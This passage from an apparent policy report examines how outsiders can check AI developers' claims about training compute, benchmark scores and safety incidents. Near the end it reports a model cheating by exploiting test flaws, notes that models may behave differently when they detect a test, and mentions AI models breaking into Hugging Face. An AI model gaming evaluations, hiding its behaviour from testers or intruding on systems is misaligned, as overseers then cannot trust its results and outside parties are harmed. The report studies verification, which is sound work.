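If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its total computing cost was between $25 million and $58 million, excluding wages. This estimate is rough because the three shares are uncertain, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without its Hailuo models. DeepSeek may also have been unusually frugal. But it would be very surprising if developing the model had cost only $5.6 million.

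DeepSeek could have owned many more than 2,048 H800s and used only 2,048 of them for this run, so the arithmetic has no bearing on the suspicion about hidden chips. Zhao and colleagues explain that their network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over two thousand.

### The European Commission's guidance

The European Commission's guidelines describe both ways of counting. Companies may choose either one and don't have to check it against the other, but they must document their method, their assumptions and how uncertain the result is. Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so DeepSeek's 8-bit operations would count in full.

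With the hardware method, a total taken straight from the chips' activity could be too high. Training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The chips do that work twice, but the guidelines let companies leave out the repeated work.

Utilisation causes larger errors. In one of the Commission's examples, an unnamed developer used H100s for 370,000 chip-hours. The Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and gets about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If utilisation was actually 35 per cent, the true total would be 30 per cent lower, which is the largest error the guidelines allow. An outsider has to guess the utilisation, although the developer can measure it.

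The easiest mistake with the model-based method is to count the wrong parameters. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number because it applies to dense models, in which every parameter is active. For DeepSeek-V3, that would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold, when the right answer is about a third of the threshold. Officials can catch the error from the hardware figures, since each chip would have had to run at six times its peak speed. This is a good reason to ask for the inputs to both formulas, even though companies need to use only one.

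The Commission allows the 30 per cent error partly because companies may have to give an estimate before training finishes. A model like DeepSeek-V3 would still be far below the threshold even if its true compute were 30 per cent higher.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, also covers both methods. It notes that operations are hard to count in complex architectures and argues for standard ways to count them.

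### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

DeepSeek-V3's training run was easy to check because pre-training took 96 per cent of the chip-hours. The final stage, which included reinforcement learning, took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2 per cent. Companies have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Outsiders seldom find out how much computing this stage used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that OpenAI hadn't published how it trained its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, and that it was unclear how far such methods would shift computing away from pre-training.

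Reinforcement learning breaks the simple formula because the model has to write its own training text. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more:

reinforcement-learning compute ≈ active parameters × (2 × tokens written + 6 × tokens learned from)

It also uses chips less efficiently, because writing text one token at a time leaves much of each chip idle. The exact utilisation is poorly known. Denain and Wu put it at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix.

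Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. During reinforcement learning the model writes 30 trillion tokens and learns from 10 trillion of them, which takes another 1.2 × 10^25. The true total is 2.4 × 10^25. Now suppose that utilisation was 35 per cent in pre-training and 10 per cent in reinforcement learning. Three outsiders with accurate but incomplete information would get very different answers:

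| What the outsider knows | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Parameters and pre-training tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Parameters, and tokens for both stages | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Total chip-hours, assuming 35% utilisation throughout | 5.4 × 10^25 |

The highest estimate is 4.5 times the lowest, even though the company has reported nothing false. A gap that would have been strong evidence of misreporting for DeepSeek-V3 is therefore weak evidence for a 2026 model, unless the company gives separate figures for each stage.

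Synthetic data, which is training text written by an AI model, also makes the total harder to check, because the samples a company discards can count towards the Commission's total too. If a company keeps one token in ten, and the model that writes the text is the same size as the one that learns from it, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to produce and 6 to learn from. Even an outsider who knew the exact size of the final dataset would count only the 6 operations used for learning.

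### What companies disclose in 2026

The leading American companies rarely publish their best models' parameter or training token counts, so outsiders can't repeat the DeepSeek-V3 calculation for those models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's September 2026 model has 552 billion parameters in a mixture of experts. As with V3, putting that total into the formula would give far too high an answer, but DeepSeek still releases weights, so people who download them can work out how many parameters are active.

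Listing documents have become a better source on spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, puts its compute bill for the first half of the year at $8.9 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

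Readers can learn little about any one model from these sums, as with other figures in securities filings. At least $4.5 billion of the half-year bill went on research and development. At $2 per H100-hour and 30 per cent utilisation, that would buy about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, 24 times California's threshold. The company could have used most of that computing power for one huge training run or spread it over thousands of experiments.

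Comparing companies' compute bills is also hard. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the computing behind these sales and books all the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 per cent of the revenue and didn't pay for the computing. Two companies doing the same amount of work could therefore have reported quite different compute bills.

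Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers devote to research, training and serving customers. These estimates are closer to what a regulator needs than a dollar total, but they don't give the compute for each model.

### What inspectors could check

An inspector with access to a company's records and data centres could check much more. Most of the research concerns treaties between rival governments, but many of the methods would also work for a regulator inspecting a company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into checking that a party used its declared computing as described and checking that it declared all of its computing.

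Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared training. Companies normally save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector who has two consecutive copies, along with the code and data used between them, can repeat that stretch of training from the earlier copy and check whether the result matches the later one.

An inspector can catch a large falsehood by checking a small sample. Suppose the records divide DeepSeek-V3's pre-training into 1,000 stretches and a tenth of them are false. An inspector who picks 30 at random has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false stretch. Re-running 30 stretches would take about 80,000 chip-hours, or 13 days on 256 chips. If only 1 per cent of the records were false, the inspector would need about 300 stretches for a similar chance, but an error that small would hardly change the total.

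The re-run needs computers that both sides trust, because the company hands over its code, data and model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "a tall order" when the two sides are governments.

To look for undeclared training, inspectors could account for every chip-hour at known sites. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm how 20.4 million of those were used, 1.2 million remain unexplained. Even at the chips' full 8-bit speed, which no training run reaches, those hours would provide 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to train a model above the European threshold. Inspectors would need an accurate count of the company's chips and would have to add up the unexplained hours across all its sites.

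Scher and Thiergart think governments could immediately start sending people to data centres to count chips and install cameras. They consider tracking chips from the factory more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. But they judge that the "vast majority" of the methods they describe need years of research.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, reach a similar view. They propose six kinds of evidence, each of which could eventually verify compliance without the others:

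| Evidence | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to introduce, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple and with precedents, but of uncertain value |
| National intelligence | In use for other treaties, but hard for third parties to confirm |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with sample re-runs | Needs research, new sensors and trusted computers |
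| Devices that record data passing between chips | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features inside the chips | Some are already common, but serious security problems remain |

Satellite images are not among the six. Baker and colleagues treat them as a less robust supplement.

One open research problem is to predict, from a description of a training job and a cluster, the best utilisation the job could achieve and how much power it should draw. Solving it would greatly improve the hardware formula, because outsiders now have to guess the utilisation. An inspector could then compare a company's declared chip-hours with its metered electricity use.

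These reports set a very high standard because they assume that a well-resourced government is trying to deceive the inspectors. A regulator dealing with a company can accept weaker technical guarantees, because it can question employees and demand documents. The European Commission, for example, could ask for the parameters, tokens, chip-hours and measured utilisation of each stage of one training run, then check the arithmetic for a current model as anyone could for DeepSeek-V3.

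## Re-running and cross-checking evaluation results

A benchmark score is easier to check than a claim about training compute, because anyone who can use the model can give it the same questions and count the correct answers. Re-running a test exposes a score that the company made up. It is less useful when the company did measure the score, but under conditions different from those its customers get.

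### How a correct score can mislead

A company can give a false impression with an accurate score if it:

- tests a different version of the model from the one it releases;
- allows more attempts or computing time per question than users will get;
- chooses a favourable set-up, such as a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions;
- runs many tests and publishes only the best results;
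- tests the model on questions that were in its training data, which researchers call contamination and which can happen without anyone intending it.

Extra attempts can make a big difference. A model with a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 76 per cent chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts.

The scaffold can matter as much to a score. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported 99.99 per cent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The Arc Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, got 99.9 per cent with a particularly powerful scaffold but 63 per cent with its standard one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). Neither figure is wrong, and 63 per cent was well above any other publicly released model's score. But a reader who saw only the higher figure would have a poor idea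 of how Astra performs with a standard scaffold.

Comparisons with rivals are often less careful than a company's tests of its own model. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. The developers had re-run the rival models under the same conditions as their own for only eight of the reports. For 22, they had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports, so a difference in scores between two models could come from how each was tested.

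### How much a score varies by chance

If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is approximately

√[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

GPQA Diamond is a widely used benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions. At that size, a score of 85 per cent has a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 80 to 90 per cent. Honest re-runs on the same questions should usually agree more closely than this, because the interval also allows for luck in which questions the benchmark contains.

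On a small benchmark, a few answers can change the score a lot. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems. Two of them are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which leaves 41 for private testing. Forlini used archived copies of OpenAI's announcement to show that its Tier 4 score for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then to 83 in about a day. Those are the scores for 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. The fall of almost ten points came from four problems, and it briefly made Astra's lead look much larger.

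OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs, and that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimates. Some of the changes were unfavourable to OpenAI, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark. But Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2 to 2 per cent just as the page became widely available, then went back to 4.2. The quick reversals look more like a rushed launch than a plan, though many early readers saw the more flattering figures. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card doesn't say how many items the hallucination test has. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate whether a change of 2.2 points is larger than chance would produce.

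### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a company's score and an independent one concerns o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, when other models were solving less than 2 per cent. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that this took "aggressive test-time compute settings", which gave the model a lot of computing time for each problem. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published its own result of about 10 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

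The 15-point gap is too large to be explained by chance. Epoch AI tested o3 on 290 problems, and OpenAI probably used an earlier set of 180. With samples of those sizes, the gap is about four standard errors.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* gives several other reasons for the lower score. The December version used more computing power than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold, and the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty. In December, OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's later result, so a careful reader could have expected about 10 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation provided separate evidence that the model had changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse on the foundation's reasoning tests than the December preview.

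The episode attracted more suspicion because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and had access to the solutions, except for 50 whose solutions Epoch AI planned to withhold. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about this. OpenAI could in principle have trained o3 on the solutions, but the released version would then probably have kept much of the advantage, so a change of model and computing time fits the evidence better.

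Neither figure was a very good measure of mathematical ability. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the FrontierMath problems. With so many faulty problems, even a perfect mathematician might have scored less than 60 per cent on the old version. Both organisations had used flawed problems, though, so the errors don't account for the gap between them. (The benchmark is no longer out of reach: OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6 per cent of Tier 4.)

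### How large the usual gap is

On simple question-and-answer tests, companies' scores are usually close to independent ones. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for one leading model from each of eight developers, up to GPT-5 in 2025:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
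| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, but Epoch AI's test would flag a company only for a gap of about 4 to 6 points. The threshold is that high because the standard errors include variation from the choice of benchmark questions, even though both sides used the same questions. The Mistral score came from a third party that the company endorsed, and the other seven gaps average 1.1 points in the companies' favour. The comparison rules out large exaggeration on this benchmark, but not regular exaggeration by a point or two.

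SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) made a broader comparison and found a larger gap. It matched 194 self-reported scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark, mainly from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The self-reported scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

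The five-point average is a rough figure. The project used an AI model to match the names of models and benchmarks across databases, and SPAR Research's *How We Built This* lists problems including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. If a company reports the score of its reasoning version and the database pairs it with an ordinary one, the gap reflects a bad match. The same page presents a pair with a 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0.

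Independent testers also make mistakes, and these usually lower the model's score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that when its analysts ran the same open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on another benchmark depending on how the tester connected to its model.

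Artificial Analysis initially scored Meta's Llama 4 models too low in April 2025 because it rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, the smaller model's score on its overall index rose from 36 to 43 (The Decoder, 2025). Anyone who had compared Meta's claims with the first score would have blamed Meta for the tester's error. In the measurement model, this kind of error biases the independent signal downward, so the average residual would be positive even if every company were honest.

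One solution is to reproduce a published score before measuring anything new. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, did this before judging DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. It reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond to confirm that it was running the model correctly (CAISI, 2026). A poor result on another test was then less likely to be the tester's fault.

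### The choice of tests

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 show how much the selection of benchmarks can matter. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had decided which benchmarks to use before it saw the results. The table gives some of its scores, alongside those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that DeepSeek's figures made look comparable:

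| Benchmark | Access to questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% |

To detect selective reporting, an outsider has to run tests that the company left out. They should choose those tests before seeing any results, because otherwise they, like the company, could pick the tests whose results suit them.

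CAISI isn't neutral, because it compares American models with Chinese ones for the American government. Readers also have to take its private benchmarks, such as PortBench, on trust, because nobody else can re-run them.

### New questions and private ones

DeepSeek V4 was far behind even on the hacking challenges, which are public, so this table doesn't establish that the model had seen the public questions in training. Such contamination is common, though. A 2024 study cited in *Why the Leaderboard Lies* found that the share of contaminated questions ranged from trivial to almost half, depending on the benchmark.

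A better way to detect contamination is to write new questions that closely match the old ones. Researchers did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They commissioned a new set, GSM1k, with the same style and difficulty, and kept it private. A model that has learned arithmetic should score about the same on both sets, so a lower score on GSM1k suggests that the model memorised GSM8K. Several families of models scored lower on GSM1k.

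The new questions might be slightly harder by accident, so an analyst should compare the suspect model with others:

contamination effect = (old score − new score) for the suspect model − (old score − new score) for reference models

Suppose a suspect model scores 85 per cent on the old questions and 76 on the new ones, while reference models fall from 85 to 83. The estimated effect of contamination is 9 − 2 = 7 points. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error of the suspect model's fall is about 1.8 points, so the result would be strong evidence of contamination. With 100 questions in each, the standard error would be 5.6 points, and the result could easily be chance. The method can't detect contamination that the reference models share.

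Today's private benchmarks are mostly new tests instead of matched copies, which makes them harder to interpret. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) provides an example. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said that its model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two science and mathematics tests but found that GLM-5.2 was well behind on software:

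| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 11.8 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 19.0 |

The gap between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 is seven points wider on the private test than on the public one. This alone does not show contamination, because a given difference in ability produces a smaller gap when scores are close to 100 per cent. Comparing the odds of success, which are the percentage solved divided by the percentage failed, allows for this effect. Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both tests, so the results are no evidence that GLM-5.2 had memorised the public questions. They are still good evidence that Z.ai's claim was too generous.

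For DeepSeek V4, the result of the same calculation depends on which model it is compared with. Its disadvantage is larger on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified when the other model is Opus 4.6, but slightly smaller when it is Opus 4.8. A matched copy of SWE-bench would answer the question much better, because PortBench asks models to rewrite programs in another language instead of fixing bugs.

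Keeping test questions private takes effort, because an evaluator has to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that only the developer can run. CAISI avoided this with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 by downloading the weights and running the models itself, which isn't possible with the leading American models.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins against it about 64 per cent of the time. The questions are new each day, so a company can't train its model on them in advance. But it could test many versions privately and make only one of them public.

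Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million votes and found 27 private versions that Meta had tested in the month before it released Llama 4. They argue that picking the best of many versions inflates the winner's score even when none is truly better. The size of this effect depends on how much the measured scores vary:

expected gain = *c* × standard deviation of the scores

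where *c* is about 0.6 for the best of two versions, 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.0 for the best of 27. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. They do, and the scores differ by only a little over one standard error. But this doesn't refute the argument, because a company that can discard results benefits from such noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 10 points for each copy, so the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high.

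LMArena had a stronger case on how large the effect is and how long it lasts. Its own analysis gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks towards zero as people cast new votes on the released model. The simulation by Singh and colleagues gave much larger gains, though their paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores themselves.

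New votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. When the private versions really differ, the winner keeps the rest of its advantage. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena considers testing several versions useful because it helps companies find their best model. But a company that can try 27 versions will end up with one that suits the voters better than a rival's single version, although it may be no better at anything else.

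The two sides also disagree about who had this opportunity. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can test as many versions as LMArena's system can handle. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories during the period they studied. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by LMArena's first reply and argued that it ignored the central complaint, that companies can hide their poor results.

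A company may release a different version of a model from the one ranked on a leaderboard, as Meta did with Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model was second on LMArena's leaderboard, and acknowledged using an "experimental chat version". Voters seemed to like this version's long, heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoji. The standard version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

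Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed uneven results elsewhere to hosting services that were still setting the models up, and Artificial Analysis's mistake suggests he was at least partly right. In January 2026, however, Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving Meta after a falling-out, but his account agrees with what LMArena had found.

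The discrepancy between the experimental and downloadable versions of Maverick appeared only when LMArena put the downloadable one through the same voting. Re-running a standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed it, because Epoch AI's score for Maverick on GPQA Diamond was within one standard error of Meta's.

### Predicting a score from other benchmarks

When nobody can re-run a test, an analyst can still ask whether the published score fits the model's results elsewhere. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced in an earlier form, places models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula is

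expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores of many models, which lets it compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. It also estimates how widely scores on each benchmark scatter around the predictions.

To check a company's claims, an analyst should calculate the model's capability only from tests that others ran. Otherwise, any inflated scores would raise the prediction used to check them. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, of which 14 use scores reported by developers. Most of those 14 are older tests, so leaving them out should make little difference to estimates for recent models.

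Here is an invented example. A company reports that its new model got 78 per cent on a benchmark of 200 questions. Independent tests put the model's capability at 150, with a standard error of 2. The benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.10, so

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 62 per cent

and the residual is 16 points. The standard error from the number of questions is 2.9 points, which gives the reported score a 95 per cent confidence interval from 72 to 84 per cent. The prediction is far outside this interval, and an analyst who stopped there would think the claim almost impossible.

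That interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. Suppose past scores on this benchmark typically scatter by 5.8 points around the prediction, a figure that already includes the luck of 200 questions. The uncertainty about the model's capability adds another 4.7 points:

standard error of the residual = √(5.8² + 4.7²) ≈ 7.5 points

About 95 per cent of honest scores should therefore fall between about 48 and 77 per cent. The reported 78 per cent is just above that range, 2.1 standard errors above the prediction. If the company honestly published 20 such scores and their errors were independent, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that at least one was this far above its prediction.

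Averaging the residuals from several reported scores reduces only part of the error. With ten scores like this one, averaging would shrink the scatter of individual benchmarks from 5.8 to 1.8 points. It would not shrink the 4.7 points from uncertain capability, because the same mistake about the model's capability affects all ten predictions. The standard error of the average would still be about 5 points, so the method could miss the typical five-point gap that SPAR Research reports.

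Models also have different strengths, which one number can't represent, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four separate skills. A model trained mainly for programming should have positive residuals on programming tests and negative ones elsewhere. It would be more suspicious if the residuals were positive on the tests the company ran and negative on similar tests that others ran.

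*Coding claims vs hard evidence*, from the leaderboard site LLM Stats, compares self-reported programming results with independent benchmarks and user votes for 49 models. The correlation is 0.79, so companies' claims are quite informative. The site describes models above the line as over-claiming, which is too strong, since the choice of scaffold or ordinary noise can also put a model there.

The method works best for scores in the middle of the range. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50 per cent on FrontierMath's Tier 4 places a model on the index to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95 per cent places it only to within about 4. As models approach a benchmark's maximum score, it becomes harder to infer their ability from their scores, and a company gains less by exaggerating them.

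### Tests where a low score helps the company

A company usually prefers a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, so the methods that inflate other scores can be reversed to lower these. A tester can lower the score by allowing fewer attempts, using a weak scaffold, testing an early version of the model or counting refusals as failures.

If outsiders re-run the evaluation and get a much higher score than the company did, they have shown that the company's figure understates what the model can do. Getting the same low score is less reassuring than a match on an ordinary benchmark, because the outsiders may have made the same weak attempt as the company.

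A low score on a small test is also less reassuring than it looks. A model that fails all 20 tasks could still have a success rate of up to 14 per cent on tasks of that kind, using a 95 per cent upper confidence limit. If it fails all 50 tasks in a larger test, the limit is 6 per cent. For a dangerous ability, readers need this limit more than the score.

Outsiders who test the public version of a model will often underestimate its abilities, because the company's safeguards block dangerous requests. CAISI measured the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the safeguards around the models switched off, though the models themselves could still refuse. It then tested publicly available versions to see how well the safeguards worked. Most outside researchers can't get access to models with these safeguards off.

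A company can also leave out safety tests. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, on resistance to attackers who try to take control of the model, or on safeguards. CAISI found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and that it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing software attacks. CAISI could run these tests without Z.ai's permission because Z.ai had published the model's weights.

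Some evaluations are supposed to inform the decision to release a model, but the public can run its own tests only after the company has made that decision. Governments can sometimes test earlier. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was already available, but its weights were due for release later that month. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that it was significantly less capable at hacking than the latest leading models.

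Evaluators need the test logs as well as the model, because a final score doesn't show how the model got its answers. LayerLens' *The Score on the Box* describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A company could publish the lowest figure to look safe or the highest to look impressive, and an outsider without the logs couldn't recalculate either.

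Even complete logs may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use, because a model that detects a test can behave differently during it, much as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory emissions tests.

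## Estimating how many incidents go unreported

Outsiders can check a benchmark result by rerunning the benchmark, but they can't check for unrecorded break-ins that way. If a company reports three safety incidents in a year, readers need to know which events it had to count and how many it missed or left out. Legal definitions determine which events count, and an analyst can estimate how many are missing by comparing the company's list with one compiled by someone else.

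### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, according to AGORA's copy of the statute:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
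- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model escaping control, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction.

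Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model would therefore not, by itself, be a critical safety incident. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* reports that the requirement that someone die or be hurt was a late amendment. With a definition this narrow, an accurate count of zero may be only weak evidence that a company operates safely.

California said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Ziosi says one of the state's unfinished tasks is getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

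A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a developer that doesn't search its records never faces that deadline. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes almost the same four categories, including the requirement of death or injury. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe it has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. The 24-hour rule is similar to California's.

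The European Union's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. Under the code, theft of a model's weights is a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

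One event could therefore appear in the European count but in neither American count. California's annual summaries begin in 2027, and New York's new AI office must produce a similar report from January 2028. California's summaries will cover only incidents that the state's emergency office has reviewed. That office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

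### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. They later catch another batch and check what share is marked. Capture-recapture applies the same reasoning to lists of people or events.

Suppose a company's list has 40 incidents, an outside list has 30, and 12 incidents are on both. The outside list caught 12 of the company's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also caught 30 per cent of all incidents, its 30 entries imply a total of 100:

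total ≈ company's list × outside list ÷ overlap = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither, and the company's list is about 40 per cent complete. Because the lists share only 12 incidents, the standard error of the estimated total is about 16, and the true total could easily be anywhere from 65 to 130.

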